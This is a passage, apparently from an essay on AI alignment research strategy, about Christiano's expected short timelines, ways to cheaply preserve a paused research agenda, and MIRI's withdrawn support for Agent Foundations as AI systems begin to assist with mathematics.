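Christiano also thinks it would be a mistake to wait for the breakdown before looking for alternatives. Researchers would probably have months or years rather than decades, and emergencies would take up much of their attention. MIRI is trying to get a much longer delay, but he thinks even four years would be very hard to get.

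Keeping an agenda alive can cost much less than fully staffing it. The people leaving could write down the problem, why they stopped and what conditions would make it worth resuming, and a funder could pay someone to check once a year whether those conditions have been met. Agent Foundations didn't get much more than this. Supporters set up a network for several of its former researchers, but the network received relatively little funding.

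One of those supporters wanted the research to be ready in case AI systems could later help with it. That condition is now partly met. MIRI has reported on an OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Christiano says language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. He also warns that AI systems may remain poor at conceptual research, which makes up much of Agent Foundations. But MIRI ended its support because the work was too slow, and it estimated the pace when people had to do nearly all of the mathematics themselves.
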